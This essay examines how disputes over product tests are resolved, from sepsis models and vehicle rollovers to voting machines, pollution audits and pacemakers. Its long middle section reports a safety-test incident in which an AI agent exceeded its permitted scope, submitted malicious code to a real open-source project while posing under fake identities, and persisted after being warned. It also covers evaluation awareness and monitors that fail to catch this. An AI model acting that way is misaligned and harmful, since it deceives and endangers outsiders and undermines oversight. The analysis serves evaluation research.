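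Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as training on each hospital's own data and using an internationally agreed definition of sepsis. These changes fit Epic's argument about tuning, but they also suggest that the original needed more than customers adjusting it. In 2026 *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 stays in four health systems. The new version was clearly better at ranking patients, but it raised many alarms, most of them still false, and its performance varied between institutions.

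The outsiders could settle the factual dispute because the hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records, so Epic did not control the evidence. But these studies measure whether the model detects sepsis, not whether its alarms save lives. Finding that out requires a trial comparing patients whose doctors see the alarms with patients whose doctors do not.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

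In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. They compared the chatbot's 960 answers with doctors' judgments of how urgently each patient needed care.

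In 52% of the emergency cases, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days, to see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

OpenAI said that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection is fair if someone reads the study as showing that half of users with an emergency get dangerous advice. Real patients don't usually send a tidy clinical summary, and in a longer conversation the chatbot might ask the question that reveals the danger. But a frightened patient may leave out a crucial symptom that a doctor writing a test case would include. The chatbot could therefore do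 better or worse in real use than in the test, and OpenAI did not say which in its reply.

Estimating the harm would require knowing how many users have an emergency, what the chatbot tells them, whether they follow the advice, and how much any delay in getting care hurts them. OpenAI could estimate the first two from users' conversations, but it generally cannot see whether a user went to hospital or died. Hospitals know that, but rarely know what the patient asked a chatbot.

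Researchers could ask volunteers for permission to link their conversations to their medical records. They would also need a comparison group, because some people who got bad advice would otherwise have asked nobody and stayed at home. A chatbot could miss many emergencies and still send more people to hospital in time than would have gone in time without it. If OpenAI wants outsiders to accept that ordinary use is safer than the test suggests, a study like this would be far more persuasive than a statement about typical users.

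### Why frontier AI mostly lacks this evidence

The car studies had nearly everything needed to settle such a dispute. Police and government agencies recorded the deaths, so neither side controlled the outcome data. Researchers knew the number of crashes, the model of each car, and roughly who was driving. They could also compare many models with different test results.

AI companies know how much people use their models, but there is no comprehensive public count of the resulting harm. Death certificates don't record chatbot use. Investigators may never learn that a criminal used AI, and if they do, it can be hard to tell whether the crime would have happened anyway. For common harms such as bad medical advice or fraud, better records could solve much of this problem.

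For rare and severe harms, a more basic problem is the small number of cases. Suppose two models get equal use and one causes half as much harm as the other. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 70 harmful events in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Teoh and Lund had 357 driver deaths from ten years of records. Researchers can't wait for that many events when the harm is an engineered epidemic, and the developer would have replaced the model many times before even a few had happened.

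Researchers can still test some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. They can run a controlled trial of whether novices with a model's help complete a difficult laboratory task more often than novices without it, or study near misses that safeguards stopped. But they have to argue separately for how each result relates to the final harm. Less severe failures are common enough to count, though a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes is not necessarily less likely to cause a disaster.

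Almost no test for catastrophic risk has been shown to predict real harm. A developer can truthfully say so when its model fails a test, but the same is true of the tests the model passed.

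## Did the test conditions cause the failure?

A developer can accept a test result and still argue that the tester's setup produced it. The best check is to repeat the test with one condition changed. If the failure disappears, that condition helped to cause it. But this does not clear the product, because most failures need both a weakness in the product and a situation that exposes it. It also matters whether that situation could arise outside the test, and whether rival products fail in it too.

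### The Suzuki Samurai's altered course

In 1988 Consumers Union, the organisation behind Consumer Reports, tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small, tall four-wheel-drive vehicle. The course made drivers swerve into the next lane, as if to avoid an obstacle, and then swerve back. The regular test drivers took the Samurai through it repeatedly without tipping it up. Then the technical director, David Pittle, drove it, and it went up on two wheels. The staff changed the course to make drivers repeat the steering that had caused this, and the Samurai tipped up again. Consumer Reports rated it "not acceptable" and wrote that it "easily rolls over in turns".

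Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that the testers changed the course because the car kept passing and then steered to make it tip. A former employee recalled an editor saying that if nobody else could roll the car, he would. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the defamation claim proceed because a jury could believe Suzuki's account, but it did not decide whether the account was true.

Engineers sometimes change a test after an unexpected failure to see whether they can reproduce it, and Pittle's tip-up came before the change. Testers can also easily get a bad result by changing a test until a product fails, but rival vehicles got through the altered course without tipping up, so it would not tip just any vehicle. That does not answer Suzuki's complaint about the steering, since a driver may turn the wheel harder in a car he expects to tip.

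Small changes to such a course can matter because of how vehicles roll over. On a flat road, a rigid vehicle tips instead of sliding if its tyres grip well enough to produce a sideways acceleration, measured in g, of more than

*T* / (2*h*)

where *T* is the distance between the left and right wheels and *h* is the height of the centre of gravity. If the wheels are 1.3 metres apart and the centre of gravity is 0.65 metres up, the value is 1.0, and tyres that can manage only 0.8 g will slide first. Real vehicles also lean on their springs. When a driver swerves one way and then the other, the body's swing from the first turn adds to the second, so a car can tip below the calculated value. How far below depends on the distance between the turns and on how sharply the driver steers.

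A better test would have used a machine to steer the Samurai and its rivals identically, on both versions of the course, at gradually higher speeds. If the Samurai alone had tipped up, Suzuki could not have blamed the drivers. The regulator NHTSA later adopted this idea, and starting with the 2004 model year, its rollover ratings included a test in which a machine steers the vehicle sharply one way and then the other.

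Even a perfect steering machine could not measure how often owners swerve that hard. NHTSA considered accident records in 1988, when it refused to open a defect investigation. It found that the Samurai's rollover record was similar to those of comparable vehicles, and it criticised Consumers Union's procedure because it had not been shown to relate to real crashes.

The two sides settled in July 2004, before any jury heard the evidence. Consumers Union paid nothing, did not retract its rating, and made no admission of rigging. It said readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", and that it had never meant to imply that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. It therefore gave up a claim about everyday driving, which its test had not measured, but kept its claim about emergency swerves. The parties still disagreed about whether the test was valid.

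### Georgia's voting machines

In 2020 Georgia began using touchscreen voting machines made by Dominion Voting Systems. Each machine printed a paper ballot listing the voter's choices in words and in a QR code, and a scanner counted the votes from the code. In a lawsuit against the state, a federal court allowed the plaintiffs' expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, to examine a machine. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University studied it for about 12 weeks. Their July 2021 report described flaws that could let someone with access to the equipment change votes. The court kept the report sealed until June 2023.

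In June 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body that helps states protect elections, published an advisory listing nine vulnerabilities in the machine. It recommended precautions and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. The main dispute then shifted from whether the flaws existed to whether an attacker could reach a machine. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, dismissed the risks as theoretical because the researchers had spent months alone with the equipment in a laboratory.

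Dominion commissioned a review from MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE list. In a July 2022 report, MITRE considered six possible attacks and judged them all "operationally infeasible". It found that five could each affect only a statistically insignificant number of votes on one device at a time. But it assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software.

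That assumption had already failed in Coffee County, Georgia. On 7 January 2021, people working with allies of Donald Trump entered the county elections office with the help of local officials and copied election software and data. Other people later obtained the copies. Details of the breach became public during 2022. After the court released both reports, a group of computer-security experts asked MITRE to withdraw its report.

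The breach does not show that anyone changed a vote. Georgia had counted its 2020 presidential ballots by hand, using the printed words instead of the QR codes, and found the same winner. One county also can't show how often access controls fail. But Georgia has 159 counties, and MITRE's assumption had to hold in all of them. If each county independently had a 99% chance of keeping intruders out, the chance that all 159 succeeded would be about 20% (0.99^159). A careful review would have estimated the risk both with access controls working everywhere and with them broken in one county.

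Dominion was relying on doors, seals and staff to protect the machine, so more laboratory work on the machine could not have settled this dispute. The state could have measured how easily an attacker could get in by sending authorised testers, unannounced, to try to reach the machines in a random sample of counties. It could also have looked for actual harm by checking, after each election, that the QR codes matched the printed words on a random sample of ballots. Halderman and Springall did neither check, so their report supports a claim about the machine but not an estimate of the risk to an election. The judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked legal standing.

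### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said publicly that its own test set-up had contributed to a failure. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise that July in which AISI asked AI agents to break into a cyber range, a simulated network, and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

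The worst case involved GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. After failing to get in by permitted means, Mythos 5 detected that a machine in the range contacted GitHub. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model then submitted malicious code to a project there so that the machine would download it. The project belonged to people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote to them posing as a human and used a second fake identity to vouch for the code. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and suspected it was malicious, and a maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

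Several of AISI's choices made this possible. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Some prompts also mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such a prompt, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

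AISI said its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It added that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such events were under other conditions. But it noted that Mythos 5 had sometimes behaved this way even when the instructions made the task solvable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine, which allows a rough comparison:

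| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Most runs had no such problem, so the internet connection and missing filters cannot be the whole explanation. But the table does not measure each model's tendencies very well. The faulty prompts affected only some runs, and a weaker model may have stayed within bounds because it was unable to go beyond them. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

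### How the developers replied

In its reply of 4 August, OpenAI stressed that the prompt had named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but had not explained how they could use the open internet. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and had exposed a server containing malicious code to the internet, though the set-up did not work. Neither action was necessary for the task. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

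Anthropic's first statement was also mostly about testing. It called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, Anthropic was much blunter about its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and saying it had never seen this kind of deception aimed at real people in its own tests or in earlier incidents. In Mythos 5's favour, it found that the model had tried permitted methods first and that the faulty prompt had made success by those methods very difficult, if not impossible.

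The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given an open connection and no classifiers. This is a fair criticism of AISI's security, and AISI itself says it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. But a tester can be careless about containment and still discover something true about the model. If a failure was predictable, that is also a reason to worry about the product.

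On the same day, OpenAI reported another incident that is much easier to blame on the test. Irregular, a security company, gave OpenAI's models a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the target's name happened to belong to a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. The mistake was reasonable because the testers had supplied the name and told the model it was offline. Mythos 5, by contrast, had found its target by searching GitHub on its own.

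### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. Both replayed the worst run from saved points, with a simulator in place of the internet, and changed the information the model had. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.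 They then either let Mythos 5 resume the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

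Anthropic also replayed the run from points before the attack began. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of these replays, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. The edits hardly helped once the attack was under way.

| Start of the replay | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | None | Attack began in 83% |
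| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Note in the model's reasoning about harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Attack continued in 98% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Evidence that the developers were real | Attack continued in 95% |
| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | 16 statements that the target and internet were real | Attack continued in 25 of 25 |
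| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Attack continued in 3 of 25 |

Correcting Mythos 5's mistake about the target did not stop the attack, so an honest mistake is a poor explanation for its persistence. The lack of an explicit prohibition in AISI's prompt looks more important. Adding one reduced the attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, although with so few replays the true rate with the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. AISI could probably have prevented much of this behavior with one sentence. The omission does not excuse the model, since a user should not have to tell an agent not to attack strangers, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to.

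The table also suggests that a warning works much better before an attack than during one. But the edits differed in content as well as timing. Anthropic's early edit was a thought about harm, written into the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits were mostly facts about the target. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) says that Anthropic's later edits also indicated that the approach was wrong, which makes timing the more likely explanation. To confirm this, an investigator would have to insert the same warning at both points.

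### "Momentum" or "motivated reasoning"?

The two organisations explain the persistence somewhat differently. Anthropic's hypothesis is "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply "that its current path has been (correctly) sanctioned", according to a passage quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*. If this is right, the persistence is partly caused by the way summaries carry old decisions forward during long tasks.

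AISI hypothesizes that the model engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion lets it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued circularly that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

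Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. This is fairly strong evidence of bias, but weaker evidence about its cause. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but says it lacks the training information to confirm this.

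Both explanations could be true. Testers could compare them by giving Mythos 5 the same facts and unfinished task, but with notes that do not mention any earlier attack. It would support momentum if the model stopped attacking, and motivated reasoning if it invented new reasons to attack. AISI took a step in this direction by removing words like "persona", but the summary still included the earlier actions.

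The two investigations agree on most of the facts, but they were not fully independent. The teams shared findings while they worked. Both used Anthropic's models to simulate parts of the environment, and AISI also used one, Opus 5, to classify the results. If Opus 5 tends to misread a certain kind of behaviour, AISI's classifications may repeat that error throughout. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

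### Why newer models did better

AISI also tested whether the incident was a fluke. It built 100 simulated cyber exercises, each with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), but AISI's October results include it.

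| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
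| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low score does not always mean good conduct. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before the turn limit, and AISI thinks the model could have scored worse in longer tests.

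The results for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked in AISI's exercises. In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI says the models may instead have behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Suspicion of such a test appeared in the newer models' output much more often than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs.

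AISI distinguishes evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test of its conduct, from simulation awareness, in which it believes its surroundings are simulated. Evaluation awareness can make a model look too safe, because it may behave better than usual during the test, while simulation awareness can make it look too dangerous, because it may attack if it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But testers should not excuse an attack whenever a model says that it is in a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found models making such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, and Mythos 5 made them while attacking a real person.

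Some arithmetic shows how much work evaluation awareness would have to do. Suppose that newer models had learned nothing except to spot the test, that they never attack when they spot it, and that otherwise they attack as often as Mythos 5. If they spot it in a share *s* of runs, the observed attack rate is

60% × (1 − *s*)

Awareness could explain the whole improvement only if these models recognised nearly every exercise, silently or aloud. Mythos 5.1 would have needed to recognise 99.5% of them to produce its rate of 0.3%, and Opus 5 about 98% to produce its rate of 1%.

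Anthropic's audits suggest a lower figure. cheema reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Those audits covered other situations, and AISI's exercises may have been easier to recognise. Still, training seems likely to account for at least part of the improvement. That training could have been narrow. A model that had learned to leave GitHub projects alone during hacking exercises would do well in AISI's test without being any more careful elsewhere.

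A tester could separate the explanations by running two versions of each exercise that differ only in how artificial they look. If a model attacks more often in the realistic version, its good conduct depended partly on recognising the test. It is less reliable to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour. The ideal result is what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it.

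Convincing exercises may become harder to build, however. According to Anthropic, AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects outsiders, but an agent that cannot reach the real internet has one more clue that it is being tested.

### What a test without safeguards can show

AISI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the classifiers are meant to block unsanctioned activity, so switching them off shows what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. With them on, a model stopped at the first step of an attack might look much like one that never tried, and AISI could have mistaken the classifiers' effect for good behavior by the model.

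The July incident therefore supports the claim that Mythos 5 will sometimes attack strangers to finish a task. It does not show how often a paying customer's agent would do so. AISI acknowledges this, noting that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, the product could fail far less often than the model.

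Anthropic could support that claim with little effort by running the recorded transcripts through Fable 5's safeguards and publishing the step at which they flagged each one. It would need to report how often the same safeguards flag legitimate security work, because a filter that flags everything would catch every attack. It would also need to show what happens after a flag, since an alert that someone reads the next day would not stop an agent from sending an email.

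A separate incident involving Mythos 5 gives some reason for doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic examined it and concluded that one of its monitors, which reviews activity afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. The safeguards on Fable 5 are different and may do better, but if a model concludes that its target is fake, a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning may accept that conclusion.

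The distinction between model and product also depends on who the user is. AISI can have a developer's filters switched off because it is a trusted partner, and it warns that agents may cause harm in internal research and other privileged settings. People who work in those settings use the model without its filters, so for them that is the product. Fable 5's safeguards did nothing to protect the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, who was not a user at all.

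## Who pays the tester, and does it change the result?

Testers choose the conditions of a test and what goes into the report, and their choices may depend on who pays them. A tester who wants more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, while other testers gain money or attention when a product fails. These interests are easy to point out, but showing that one changed a result requires knowing what a disinterested tester would have found. Four economists set up a study in the Indian state of Gujarat to make that comparison.

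### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

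Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

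- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

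Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare each auditor's figure with the colleges' figure for the same outlet.

Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. If the clustering had come from factories aiming just under the limit, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. The auditors also failed to report some very low readings, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

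Across all the air and water pollutants, the new rules closed most of the gap:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. The table also allows a rough estimate of how far a regulator could trust a pass. If auditors never failed a reading that was actually within the limit, 66% of passes were genuine under the old rules (55.7/84.5) and 92% under the new ones (61.5/66.9). A fail was already believable under the old rules, because a factory had no reason to pay for a false one.

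In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm tended to report higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, mainly because they released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, since the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories less than 1.5 times over. The size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories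 in the comparison group. The estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

The four changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, and it does not prove that a central pool of money makes testers honest. There is some evidence that the bonuses helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as the bonuses began. But that comparison is between years rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor paid a generous fixed fee, with nobody checking, could keep the money and skip the measurements.

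They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They caution that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

### Garages that compete for drivers

A tester may depend on a customer even when the fee for the test is fixed and small. New York State sets the price of a car emissions test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by offering a discount. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. They could also take their repair work elsewhere, and that work may be worth far more to the garage than the test.

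In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. After controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the area, they found that each additional rival facility within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.09 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

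The effect is small, and because competition was not randomly assigned, areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But two findings fit leniency better than most alternatives. The 442 facilities that tested only their own organisations' vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. Among garages less than a year old, which badly needed customers, the pass rate rose about four times as steeply with competition as among established ones.

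The effect also appeared only in cars from model years before 2001. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which are not ready again until the car has been driven a substantial amount. The test allowed two unready indicators in the older cars but only one in newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on older ones. This is good evidence of cheating, though older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient garage more failures to overlook.

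The companies audited in Gujarat wanted to pass, so competition for their business encouraged auditors to be lenient. An AI developer that can choose among several evaluators can likewise look for a lenient one. Removing the fee does not remove the problem, because evaluators who test OpenAI's models unpaid still need access to the next model. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured whether these incentives make AI evaluators more lenient.

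### Favourable drug trials

Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but a sponsor can also get a favourable result from accurate ones. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on whether drug and device studies turn out differently when the manufacturer pays. They did so for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, the main finding was that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked. If 60 out of 100 other studies were favourable, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results, though only six papers had examined this.

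Lundh and colleagues found that the flaws covered by standard checklists for trials could not explain the difference. A sponsored trial can be carefully run and still favour the sponsor, because much of the sponsor's influence comes before measurement begins or after it ends. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question, the design of the study and selective reporting among the ways a sponsor can affect the outcome. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Every reading in such a trial could be correct, so repeating the measurements, which exposed the false reports in Gujarat, would not reveal the bias.

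However, companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work, so a higher rate of favourable results does not prove that the results are wrong. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 of the 75 papers in the review dealt with the size of the benefit, but their data were too different to combine. The review therefore shows that sponsored studies favour the product more often, but does not measure how much they may exaggerate its benefits.

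### The bet against St. Jude Medical

In 2016 the security company MedSec examined pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from several major manufacturers. *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016) reports that MedSec's researchers were stunned by how poorly St. Jude Medical had protected its devices. MedSec took the findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. The Fiscal Times reported that Muddy Waters agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits from the bet.

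Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 and disclosed its short position in St. Jude Medical. In the text reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, the firm said it had seen demonstrations of two types of attack, argued that the devices should be recalled, and saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years. The shares fell 10% that day before closing 5% down, according to Lincoln Daily News. St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" in a statement carried by MPO (2016), and soon sued for defamation.

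Researchers at the University of Michigan then examined one piece of the evidence, a screenshot of error messages that Muddy Waters had printed as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. The team got the same messages from a properly working defibrillator of the same model. The device shows these errors whenever its wires are not connected to a heart, according to the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). Kevin Fu, a computer scientist on the team, stressed that they were calling the report inconclusive, not false. Fu had co-founded a medical security start-up and ran a research centre with outside sponsors, but the team declared no financial relationship with either side.

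In October, Muddy Waters and MedSec presented a report by Bishop Fox, a security company they had hired for the lawsuit. It found their claims "by and large, accurate", according to TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016). The cryptographer Matthew Green, who worked on the report, disclosed in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that Bishop Fox had paid him for a few days' work and that Muddy Waters' lawyers had retained the team. St. Jude could reasonably ask for confirmation from someone its opponents were not paying.

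In January 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, confirmed that hackers could exploit vulnerabilities in St. Jude's devices (Fortune, 2017). On the same day, a US government team that handles flaws in industrial and medical equipment published an advisory, later updated as ICS-CERT's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017). It credits MedSec with finding that the transmitter in a patient's home did not verify that it was communicating with St. Jude's website. By then, St. Jude had also confirmed the flaw.

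In August, ICS-CERT published a second advisory, *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). It credits MedSec with discovering that a nearby attacker could send unauthorised commands to a pacemaker or drain its battery by waking it repeatedly. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, issued a software update for 465,000 pacemakers. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, this was the FDA's first recall over a cybersecurity risk.

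The flaws MedSec found were real, regardless of its share of the profits. But the screenshot was still poor evidence of an attack, even after the flaws were confirmed. Muddy Waters also seems to have exaggerated the consequences. ICS-CERT judged that an attacker would need a high level of skill, and the FDA had no reports of harm to patients. Doctors could install the pacemaker update at a routine visit, and Abbott built it into new devices, so the recall came nowhere near keeping them off the market for two years. For some patients, the update might even have been more dangerous than the flaws, since Abbott warned that it could, at worst, stop a pacemaker working altogether.

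Knowing a tester's motive helps a sceptic decide what to check. Sceptics of Gujarat's auditors had reason to check the passes, while sceptics of Muddy Waters had reason to check how severe the flaws were and whether the evidence had an innocent explanation. The Michigan team checked Muddy Waters's claims in five days.

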